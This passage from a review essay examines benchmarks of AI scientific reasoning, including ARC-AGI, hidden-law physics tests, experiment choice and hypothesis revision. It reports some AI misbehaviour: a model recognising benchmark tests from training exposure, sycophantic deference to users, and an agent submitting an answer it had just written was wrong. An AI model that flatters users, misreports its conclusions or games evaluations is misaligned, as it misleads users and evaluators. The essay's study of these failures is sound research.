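| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
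| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% |

The last figure comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Because the system ran offline, it couldn't consult a commercial model during the test. With 120 puzzles, chance in which ones the designers included could move a score like this by about five points either way. That makes the order of the leading teams uncertain, but it is far too little to explain a rise from 24 to 91.

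The more serious doubt concerns what the systems had learned beforehand. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) described a new kind of overfitting, a term that normally means learning the training examples so closely that a system fails on new ones. The evidence came from the organisers' own tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends each grid to a model as rows of numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently learned enough about ARC in training to recognise the test from its layout.

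A model that knows the public ARC puzzles well can do better on private ones it has never seen if the two sets are similar enough, and keeping the private set secret doesn't prevent this. ARC Prize believes that this has helped models on both versions of the benchmark, by accident or by design, but can't say by how much. On Chollet's measure, a score therefore shows less intelligence in such a model than the same score would in a system that had never been exposed to ARC. ARC Prize still wrote that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and could adapt to tasks some distance from what they knew.

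### Saturation

Faisal describes ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had already called both earlier versions saturated when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 because the best model barely outscored the middling one. A saturated test can't measure much further progress, and people may conclude too readily that machines have mastered the ability it is named after.

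Defenders answer that a saturated benchmark has done its job. The Decoder adds that saturating the first two versions of ARC took real breakthroughs in what AI could do. The organisers study how systems passed and then build something harder. Faisal reports that the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Chollet has set an end point for this process, which can look like moving the goalposts. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, no single score could establish general intelligence. The evidence would be that people had searched for more such tasks for a long time and found none, and it would be more convincing the harder and more imaginatively they had looked.

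### In defence of fixed tests

Fixed tests are cheap to run and give comparable scores, as Chollet says. NVARC's winning system cost 20 cents a puzzle, or about $24 for the whole private set. Much of the best evidence against benchmarks comes from analysing their scores. Desai and colleagues could compare 53 models, and check that their findings held for models from before and after October 2024, only because the items had stayed the same.

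Private items still limit preparation, because a team can practise on similar puzzles but can't look up the answers. Contest entries also have to work within a computing limit. These restrictions rule out some of the alternative explanations for a high score. The organisers also now make a fairly modest claim for the first two versions, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". They thereby concede that static puzzles cover only part of the experimental cycle, but maintain that the part they cover is real.

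The strongest evidence in ARC's favour came in 2024. Years of building larger language models had hardly raised the score on ARC-AGI-1, and then o3, which worked in a different way, raised it by about 80 points. Chess is only a partial parallel, because o3 was a general-purpose model that could also write software and answer questions about history. Within days of o3's announcement, researchers knew from the score that something important had changed and that they should find out what. The score couldn't show how o3 had solved the puzzles, or how much its familiarity with ARC had helped.

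## Forming hypotheses and choosing experiments

A system that solves an ARC puzzle by reasoning has to come up with the rule itself. Producing candidate rules or explanations to test is called hypothesis generation. It is usually the hard part of an ARC puzzle, because checking a rule against three pairs of grids is easy. An experimenter also has to generate hypotheses, and then decide what to look at next.

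### Where hypotheses come from

The task is easiest when the candidate hypotheses are already listed and the solver only has to pick one. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took formulas from recent scientific papers, made an altered version of each, and built simulations that followed either the original or the altered formula. In one kind of task, an AI agent sees both formulas and runs experiments to find out which one the simulation follows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got more than 95 per cent of these right after a single experiment.

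In other tasks the solver has no list of possible rules, but it knows what parts a rule can contain and can search through their combinations. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the exponents and operations in known laws of physics. For an altered law of gravity, an agent chooses two masses and a distance, sees the resulting force, and tries to work out the formula. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the relevant variables in each task are already known. The agent therefore has a language of rules, which consists of every formula it can build from those variables, some numbers and the usual mathematical operations.

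Forming a hypothesis is hardest when the solver lacks a concept that the hypothesis requires. Some of the simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contain invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. An agent that only considers formulas relating visible particles will never find the law, however thoroughly it searches, because it first has to invent the concept of hidden matter.

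Zhao and colleagues' results give an idea of how much a list of candidates helps. When GPT-6 Astra had to find the altered formulas without one, it had solved only 30.6 per cent of the tasks by the eighth experiment, although it may still have been experimenting on some of the others.

The line between searching for a concept and inventing one is unclear. A general programming language can express any rule a computer can follow, so inventing a concept is in principle just a longer search, and AIXI relies on such a search instead of imagination. No real solver can search that far, so in practice a concept is new to a solver if the solver's usual ways of building rules wouldn't produce it in a reasonable time. Deutsch's objection that Bayesian updating only chooses among existing ideas is about such concepts.

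### Why data never single out one rule

Any finite set of observations fits many rules, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used this problem in designing a version of Wason's number task for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. One of their starting triples, −9, 55, −71, fits several rules that could be the hidden one: all three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, or at least one number is a multiple of three.

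More data would eliminate some of the rules but always leave others. The formulas 2n and 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) both give 2, 4, 6 for the first three numbers, but the first formula then gives 8 and the second gives 14. If the fourth number turns out to be 8, the second formula is ruled out, but it is still possible to write another that fits all four numbers and differs from 2n on the fifth.

A solver that treated all rules as equally likely would learn nothing from its tests about cases it hadn't tested. Suppose the triples are made of whole numbers from 1 to 100, which gives a million triples, and a "rule" is any way of marking each one "yes" or "no". After a thousand tests, exactly half of the rules that fit every result would predict "yes" for any untested triple and half would predict "no", so the solver has to prefer some rules to others before it can predict anything.

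Most people and most learning systems prefer simple rules. "Rising numbers" is shorter than "rising numbers, unless one of them is 73", so a solver would try it first. This preference doesn't prove that the world is simple, and what counts as simple depends on the language in which the rules are written, the problem Bennett raised with Legg and Hutter's measure. But some such preference is unavoidable, and a good fit to the data can't replace it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a nuclear-physics task in which a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

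Solvers also tend to prefer rules they already know. Zhao and colleagues gave nine models four observations each from simulations of classic scientific laws. On average, the models found the exact formula in 58.6 per cent of attempts when the law was real, but no model ever found it when the law had been altered. Familiarity probably explains much of the difference, but the alterations also made some formulas more complicated, and four observations may have been too few to identify them.

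### What an ARC puzzle leaves out

A defender of static puzzles can fairly object that an ARC puzzle already requires a hypothesis, and arguably more imagination than the 2-4-6 task does. Wiemann and colleagues contrast ARC with scientific discovery, where they say the investigator must work out which features are relevant from noisy experiments. They are right that ARC lacks noisy experiments, but an ARC solver must also work out which features are relevant, so the objection is sound with respect to hypothesis generation.

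ARC leaves out the decisions that Wason's students had to make about what to test next and when to stop. The solver also needs only the correct output for the test grid, so two different rules that agree on that grid get the same score. An experimenter who wants to predict new cases has to find out which rule is right.

### What a test is worth

An experimenter with several rules in mind wants a test on which they disagree. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment's result will reduce uncertainty among hypotheses. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

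H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability the solver gives to hypothesis h, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If one hypothesis is certain, H is 0. If two are equally likely, it is 1 bit, and if four are, it is 2 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment x is:

EIG(x) = H − Σ P(y | x) · H(after y)

The sum runs over the possible results, y. P(y | x) is the probability of getting result y from experiment x, and H(after y) is the uncertainty that would remain.

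Suppose someone who has seen 2-4-6 thinks four rules are equally likely: even numbers rising by two, any numbers rising by two, any rising numbers, and any numbers at all. Their starting uncertainty is 2 bits.

| Triple to test | Rules that predict "yes" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | All four | 0 bits |
| 1-3-5 | All except "even numbers rising by two" | 0.81 bits |
| 6-4-2 | Only "any numbers at all" | 0.81 bits |
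| 1-2-3 | "Any rising numbers" and "any numbers at all" | 1 bit |

The test 8-10-12 gives no information because the answer will be "yes" whichever rule is true. The test 1-3-5 has a one in four chance of a "no", which would leave one rule and no uncertainty, and a three in four chance of a "yes", which would leave three rules and 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. With 1-2-3, either answer leaves two rules and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit.

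A solver who starts with 1-2-3 can always identify the rule in two tests. After a "yes", the solver can try 3-2-1, which fits "any numbers at all" but not "any rising numbers". After a "no", 1-3-5 will show whether the numbers have to be even. A solver who starts with 1-3-5 may need only one test or as many as three, and will need 2.25 on average. Wason's 19-year-old student started with 1-3-5, then tried two triples that could not distinguish between any of the three remaining rules.

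The best test also depends on what the solver already believes. If the solver gives "even numbers rising by two" a probability of 85 per cent and each of the other hypotheses 5 per cent, then testing 1-3-5 yields an expected 0.61 bits of information and testing 1-2-3 only 0.47, because 1-3-5 separates the most probable hypothesis from all the others.

AI agents sometimes choose tests well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put agents in simulated rooms where balls and boxes break some law of physics. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball both changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. Another red-blue collision would look the same either way. GPT-6 Astra instead made two red balls collide,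 which would leave both red if balls swapped colours but turn both blue if they flipped. Both stayed red, which fits swapping.

### When to test what you expect to be true

Wason's experiment made it look like a mistake to test cases that fit one's own hypothesis. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this habit, which they called positive testing, is often sensible. Whether it works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule:

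| Hypothesis | True rule | Tests that can refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rising by two | Any rising numbers | Only triples that break the hypothesis, such as 1-2-3 |
| Any rising numbers | Rising by two | Only triples that fit the hypothesis, such as 1-2-3 |
| Even numbers | Any rising numbers | Some that fit it, such as 6-4-2, and some that break it, such as 1-2-3 |

Positive testing cannot show that a hypothesis is wrong when the hypothesis is a narrower version of the truth, as it was for most of Wason's students. It works well when both the hypothesis and the truth cover only a small share of the possible cases. Suppose a beetle eats 20 of the 1,000 plants in a region, and a biologist's hypothesis picks out 20 plants, of which ten are right. Offering the beetle a random plant that fits the hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of showing that the hypothesis is wrong, compared with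 about 1 per cent for a random plant from the other 980.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) contains 100 games in which positive testing, or proposing examples that fit the current hypothesis, is a bad strategy. The player sees three things from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, but the hidden rule is broader, such as "animals". The player then has up to 20 turns to propose other sets of three. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, solving 75 per cent of the games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were positive. Models without extended reasoning used positive tests most of the time and solved at most 41 per cent. The design of the games partly explains why fewer positive tests went with better scores. A model that habitually tested outside its hypothesis would score well here but might do badly if the true rule were narrower than its first guess.

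Jhaveri and colleagues found that 11 somewhat older models discovered more number rules when instructed to consider opposites or counterexamples. Their average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent. But challenging one's own guess is only part of the skill. When the researchers let one model, Qwen3-32B, reason at length before answering, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent even though it tested against its own guesses much less often, probably because it was thinking of better rules.

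### When the right rule is missing

A serious limit of expected information gain is that the right hypothesis must be on the solver's list. Suppose the hidden rule is "the three numbers are not all the same". The solver with the four rules above tests 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, and gets "yes" both times. The only rule left is "any numbers at all", so its probability rises to 100 per cent and the formula gives every further test a value of zero. The solver is now certain of the wrong rule, although testing 5-5-5 would reveal the mistake.

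Setting aside some probability for "a rule I haven't thought of" helps only a little. It keeps the solver from becoming certain, but an unknown rule makes no predictions, so nobody can calculate which test is most likely to reveal it. The solver needs some other reason to try an odd case like 5-5-5.

*Numberwang*, a small early pilot experiment, tested whether 11 leading language models of late 2024 could discover ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. One rule was that the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers. Each model saw three lists that obeyed the rule and could then propose five lists at a time for up to 19 rounds. The models found 11 per cent of the rules on average, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four of the ten. Success sometimes depended on whether a model's first set of guesses happened to include something close to the true rule. The experimenters had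 told the models to avoid confirmation bias, but many still didn't try to refute their guesses. About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model didn't produce its answer in a valid format.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed in two sets of simulated experiments. On enzyme chemistry, its most common error was exploring too narrow a range of hypotheses. On NewtonBench, it was making claims that its own data didn't support. The researchers built a harness that records which observations remain unexplained, uses that record to prompt new hypotheses, and has the model compare four candidates before choosing one. With the same number of experiments, this raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9 per cent over the best rival harness. The harness still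 relies on the model to think of the hypotheses.

### Tests with hidden laws

NewtonBench is the best known of several tests that combine forming hypotheses with choosing experiments. Zheng and colleagues made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones and placed each in three settings. In the simplest, the agent measures the effect of the law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent must separate its effect from those of other laws it already knows. GPT-5, the best of 11 models from 2025, found the correct form of the law in 75.9 per cent of all tasks, but in only 40.3 per cent of those that placed the most heavily altered laws in the most complex systems.

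Some of the stronger models did worse when they could write and run code. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models used the code to refine a formula that already fitted fairly well when they should have been looking for a different one. Their only evidence is a correlation between using code and exploring less.

DiscoverPhysics requires more invention. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds with strange physics, including extra dimensions of space and forces that reverse over time. An agent places particles, watches how they move, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It passes if its predictions are accurate and its explanation closely matches the true law. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models, passed 26 per cent of the worlds at the first attempt and 50 per cent within five. GPT-5.5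 passed 22 and 36 per cent respectively.

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7. Its failures came mostly from never considering the right kind of law, while Claude's had more varied causes, including poorly designed experiments. Neither model could reliably handle the worlds with the most hidden structure, such as unseen matter or extra dimensions. This fits the idea that inventing a concept is a separate task from finding a formula, and a harder one.

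Wiemann and colleagues also replaced the agents' chosen experiments with random ones. Both leading models did worse, so their own choices had been helping. The change made little difference to the open-source models, which suggests that their choices were little better than random.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests with eight observations or fewer, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.3 per cent of the altered laws when the researchers chose the observations and 30.6 per cent when it chose its own. But the researchers planned their set, which probably made it more useful than a random one, and the comparison counts an agent as having failed if it chose to run a ninth experiment. Without that limit, GPT-6 Astra did better with its own experiments, finding the exact formula for 16.7 per cent of the altered laws from recent papers, compared with 9.7 per cent from four preset observations. Weaker models such as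 GPT-5.6 Terra did better with the preset data.

Because these scores require an exact formula, they understate the agents' practical grasp of the simulations. About half of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from not recovering the exact equation, and Zhao and colleagues note that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can come very close to a law without having its form. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by judging its system on forecasts of new experiments, but a good forecast can come from a formula that explains nothing. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which draws on research problems from plasma physics, glaciology and other fields, the strongest agents predicted about as well as human scientists but scored substantially lower on scientific insight.

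### Exploring without a hypothesis

All of these agents knew that they were looking for a law. Real investigations often start before anyone has a question, and the people whom Liu and colleagues recorded playing ARC-AGI-3 often explored without one. Expected information gain can't guide such exploration because there are no hypotheses to compare, but exploring can still produce a surprising observation that suggests a hypothesis.

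Yang and colleagues tested this by telling agents only to explore. In 14 of the 15 simulated rooms, one law of physics was different. To get credit, an agent had to report the altered law correctly and support its report with experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, and the 11 other models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law as often as GPT-6 Astra, but its experiments never fully supported its report.

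In one room, a constant force drives a red ball northward, and any push or throw briefly pauses the force. GPT-6 Astra was about to test a collision when the red ball suddenly started moving. It postponed the collision, measured the delay, and worked out what caused the pauses. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered a similar restart but continued with its original plan, so it missed the law without having formed a hypothesis to test.

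When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. The agent had therefore struggled partly because it didn't notice what to investigate, but it still missed most of the laws even with this help. Models also over-interpreted what they saw in the room with ordinary physics, where 36.1 per cent of all reports claimed a nonexistent law or explained normal behaviour without enough evidence.

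*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which an agent learns from surprise. The agent predicts the result of each action and forms hypotheses when the prediction fails. In the paper's example, it expects a chemical to be stable up to 120 °C, but the chemical breaks down at 100 °C. The cause might be the temperature, the length of heating or the container, so the agent keeps all three explanations until a test separates them. It runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision it has to make. In a simulated reactor laboratory, the system completed 83.3 per cent of the normal tasks and 58.3 per cent of the hard ones, while every other harness tested completed none. The harness also includes tools for fitting numerical laws, so learning from surprise may not account for all of its advantage.

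### When to stop

Each further experiment takes time or money, and at some point it is better to answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the decision with four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. An agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and found nothing, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. A guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Lifting cup 2 settles the question, because if the cylinder isn't there, it must be under cup 4. Even if a correct answer is worth less the later it comes, lifting cup 2 is better than guessing unless the delay would reduce the answer's value by more than half.

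In these tasks, the computer running the simulation can calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allows, so the researchers could tell an informed answer from a lucky guess. They told three models that handle both images and text to write down, before each action, which answers they thought were still possible, and to answer only when the evidence identified a single one. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the model had just written that several answers were possible, it still committed to one of them between 3 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task.

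Sin and colleagues then trained the models with rewards for continuing while several answers were possible and for answering once the evidence was sufficient. Premature guesses fell to between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent of the turns where several answers were still possible. On the three benchmarks, the share of attempts that ended in an answer backed by sufficient evidence rose from 8 to 51 per cent, from 0.4 to 12 per cent, and from 36 to 74 per cent. The models improved mainly because they waited longer. They didn't choose more informative actions, and they were no more accurate given the same amount of evidence. Knowing when to stop therefore seems to be a separate skill from choosing a good experiment, and a test that marks only final answers would not distinguish between them.

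These tasks had a complete list of possible answers. Deciding when to stop is harder when the right answer might not be on the list, because the agent can't calculate what it is missing. In Yang and colleagues' rooms, GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 turns whether it was allowed 100 or 500, sometimes with questions still open. It didn't find more laws with the higher limit.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

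Hidden-law games are cheap to run and have known answers, but it isn't obvious that skill at them carries over to research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments on eight realistic problems in AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, which limits how much the model's programming skill affects the score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

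The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They then compared how much computing the model and the human needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. The figure is uncertain because there were only eight problems, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best human attempt was also chosen from a small pool, averaging three experts per problem. But the comparison favoured the humans on cost, since an average expert attempt cost $9,123 and one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282.

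A test like this scores the results of the chosen experiments. In Anthropic's TASTE, a model instead has to say which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers' preferences may be wrong, and Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with them only 77 per cent of the time. TasteVal avoids that problem, but only for questions with a quick and clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, fell by about half, although with so few problems this could have been chance.

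Part of choosing experiments well is predicting their results, since an experiment whose result is already certain is as useless as testing 8-10-12. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier ones. They compared the models with a simple guess that each score would stay the same as last time. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

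The human experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature for the origins of 540 solutions submitted by AI systems. None contained a major new component, and most were standard methods or combinations of them. The human experts' solutions didn't contain any new components either, so this result doesn't show that the models can't invent concepts. The problems may have rewarded good combinations of known methods, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little to make an untried idea work.

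## Revising a hypothesis in the light of evidence

After an experiment, the experimenter may need to revise the hypothesis. A change counts as revision only if evidence caused it, so anyone testing for revision must distinguish it from trying again, patching a claim to save it, and giving in to pressure.

An agent that merely tries again changes what it does but keeps its idea of the problem. In one run that Ríos-García and colleagues published, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of atoms and mistook a folder for a file. The simulation failed, and the agent rewrote its script several times. When atoms later disappeared from the simulation, it blamed rapid heating and planned to adjust the heating rate. By then its script named a file inside the folder, so it had apparently corrected its mistake, though it never wrote that it had been wrong. Even in a clear example, it can be hard to tell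 from the record whether an agent has revised its hypothesis.

Patching means keeping a hypothesis by making an excuse for the evidence against it. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the ester as its answer anyway, reasoning that simulations contain errors. The excuse could have been true, but the agent didn't check it. It could have done so, for instance, by simulating a compound whose real spectrum it knew.

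Retreating to a weaker claim is reasonable if that claim is then tested separately. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which sets agents open research problems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make part of a machine-learning method five times more efficient and failed. It then ran a new study of a twofold improvement, with additional training runs, instead of just rewording its conclusion. Wang and colleagues make this a rule in their harness, EvoBelief. A counterexample narrows a hypothesis to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent can no longer rely on the hypothesis until it finds more.

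Pressure is harder to separate from evidence, because what a person tells a model is sometimes evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that a particular answer was right, and varied who made the claim. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted the answer only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions the suggestion was right and the model's own first answer was wrong, so Opus 5 sometimes kept a wrong answer when it should have changed it. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

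*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often a user's unsupported objection turns a right answer into a wrong one, and how often a relevant reference note turns a wrong answer into a right one. A good reviser has a low first rate and a high second rate. *DISCERN* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific work, where agents that readily accept a reviewer's objections don't necessarily revise well.

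### Bayes' rule

How far a result should change a belief depends on how strongly each hypothesis predicted it. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the exact amount:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

P(H) is the confidence in hypothesis H before seeing result E, and P(H | E) is the confidence after seeing it. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of E if H is false.

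Suppose a chemist is 80 per cent confident that a sample contains copper. She adds a reagent that should turn it blue, and it stays clear. If there is copper, this will happen only if the reagent has gone off, which has a probability of 0.1. If there is no copper, the probability is 0.9, because dirty glassware occasionally turns a sample blue. The result is therefore nine times likelier if her hypothesis is false:

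P(H | E) = 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

The calculation is easier with odds. She starts at 4 to 1 in favour of copper, and dividing by nine gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 0.31. A second, independent result of the same kind gives 4 to 81, a probability of 0.05. After one contrary result she should lean against copper without ruling it out, and after two she can be fairly sure that there is no copper.

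The second result should change the chemist's confidence this much only if it is independent of the first. If she uses the same bottle again and the reagent has gone off, the second test will fail for the same reason as the first. Two clear samples tested with reagent from one bottle would leave her confidence at about 0.33.

Like expected information gain, Bayes' rule works only with the hypotheses on the list, but poor predictions can reveal that one is missing. Suppose a list has only two hypotheses, which seem equally likely, and the result of a test had a probability of one in 1,000 under the first and one in 10,000 under the second. The rule raises confidence in the first to 91 per cent, although both predicted the result very badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends checking whether any model on the list predicts the data well.

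### Why one failed prediction doesn't settle the matter

The clear sample counts against the chemist's hypothesis, but it also raises the probability that her reagent had gone off from 10 to 38 per cent. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists can't test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also relies on auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

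Sometimes evidence conflicts with a hypothesis because an instrument is faulty. In 2011 physicists working on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, which are particles with very little mass, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most of their colleagues still believed that nothing travels faster than light and suspected a mistake. The main cause of the error turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

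Sometimes an auxiliary assumption is wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also deviated slightly from the theory's predictions, so astronomers later searched for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the deviation with a new theory of gravity.

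The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos used episodes like these to argue that scientists are often right to protect a central idea for a time. He accepted changes to the auxiliary assumptions if they led to new predictions and some of those predictions came true, as with Neptune. He called a research programme degenerating if its scientists only invented excuses after the fact. But he gave no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, which limits how much his account can help someone who has to score a single decision.

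Holding on to an accepted belief can also lead scientists to reject a correct finding. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry when studying a crystal. A theorem rules this out for crystals whose structure repeats regularly, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years. The pattern and the theorem were both right, but scientists had wrongly assumed that every crystal repeats regularly. Bisht and colleagues think that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the finding, though many human experts did so too.

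### Knowing when revision is right

These cases make revision difficult to score. Rewarding an agent for every change of mind after a contrary result would reward abandoning Newton's theory because of Uranus, while rewarding persistence would reward the search for Vulcan. Scoring by outcome doesn't solve the problem, because astronomers had good reason to look for an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit after that approach had worked for Uranus. Shapira and colleagues argue that a tester should judge a revision by the evidence available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer.

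One solution is to test agents in an artificial world whose rules the tester knows, so that the tester can work out what each result implied. Another is to use Bayes' rule as the standard. Before her test, the chemist has a 26 per cent chance of ending up at 0.31 and a 74 per cent chance of ending up at 0.97, which average to 0.8, where she started. Someone who reasons consistently can expect their confidence to change, but not to rise or fall on average, because then they should have changed it already. An agent whose confidence regularly falls when it was high and rises when it was low is overreacting to new results. An agent whose confidence keeps moving further in the direction it already leaned is clinging to its earlier views. A tester can check for both patterns without knowing the right answer.

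In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this check to five leading models, which chose batches of experiments to find the best proteins, catalysts and other chemicals. Another model read their reasoning and estimated what they believed at each stage. The researchers corrected for errors in these estimates, because such errors can look like overreaction. Every model overreacted to new data, and beliefs moved most after the first batch.

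Bisht and colleagues had expected the opposite problem, that agents would discard surprising measurements as noise. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) offers some support for their view in genetics. It reports that agents responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding the data. But familiarity can't fully explain the disagreement, because Akke and colleagues found overreaction even when they gave the models the real chemical names. It seems unsafe to assume that models in general react either too little or too much to new evidence.

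### Evidence and revision in 25,000 runs

In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues published the most detailed study of how AI agents use evidence. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Four mostly involved carrying out a procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, predicting the properties of materials with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to make a molecule, required searching through many possible routes. In the remaining three, agents had to test hypotheses to find a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify metal ions in a solution, or infer the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025.

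The researchers then analysed several hundred runs in which the agents had written out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments or final answers, and had to support each label with a quotation. In a second pass it linked the steps, marking, for example, where a test addressed a hypothesis, a result contradicted one, or a new hypothesis replaced an old one. The researchers searched these networks for patterns. A result that led to no later step counted as ignored evidence, and a result that led the agent to replace its hypothesis counted as revision driven by refutation.

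Agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised after a refutation in 26 per cent. In 71 per cent they never changed a hypothesis at all. They brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis in only 7 per cent. The three models differed considerably:

| Share of runs with each pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
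| Revision driven by refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

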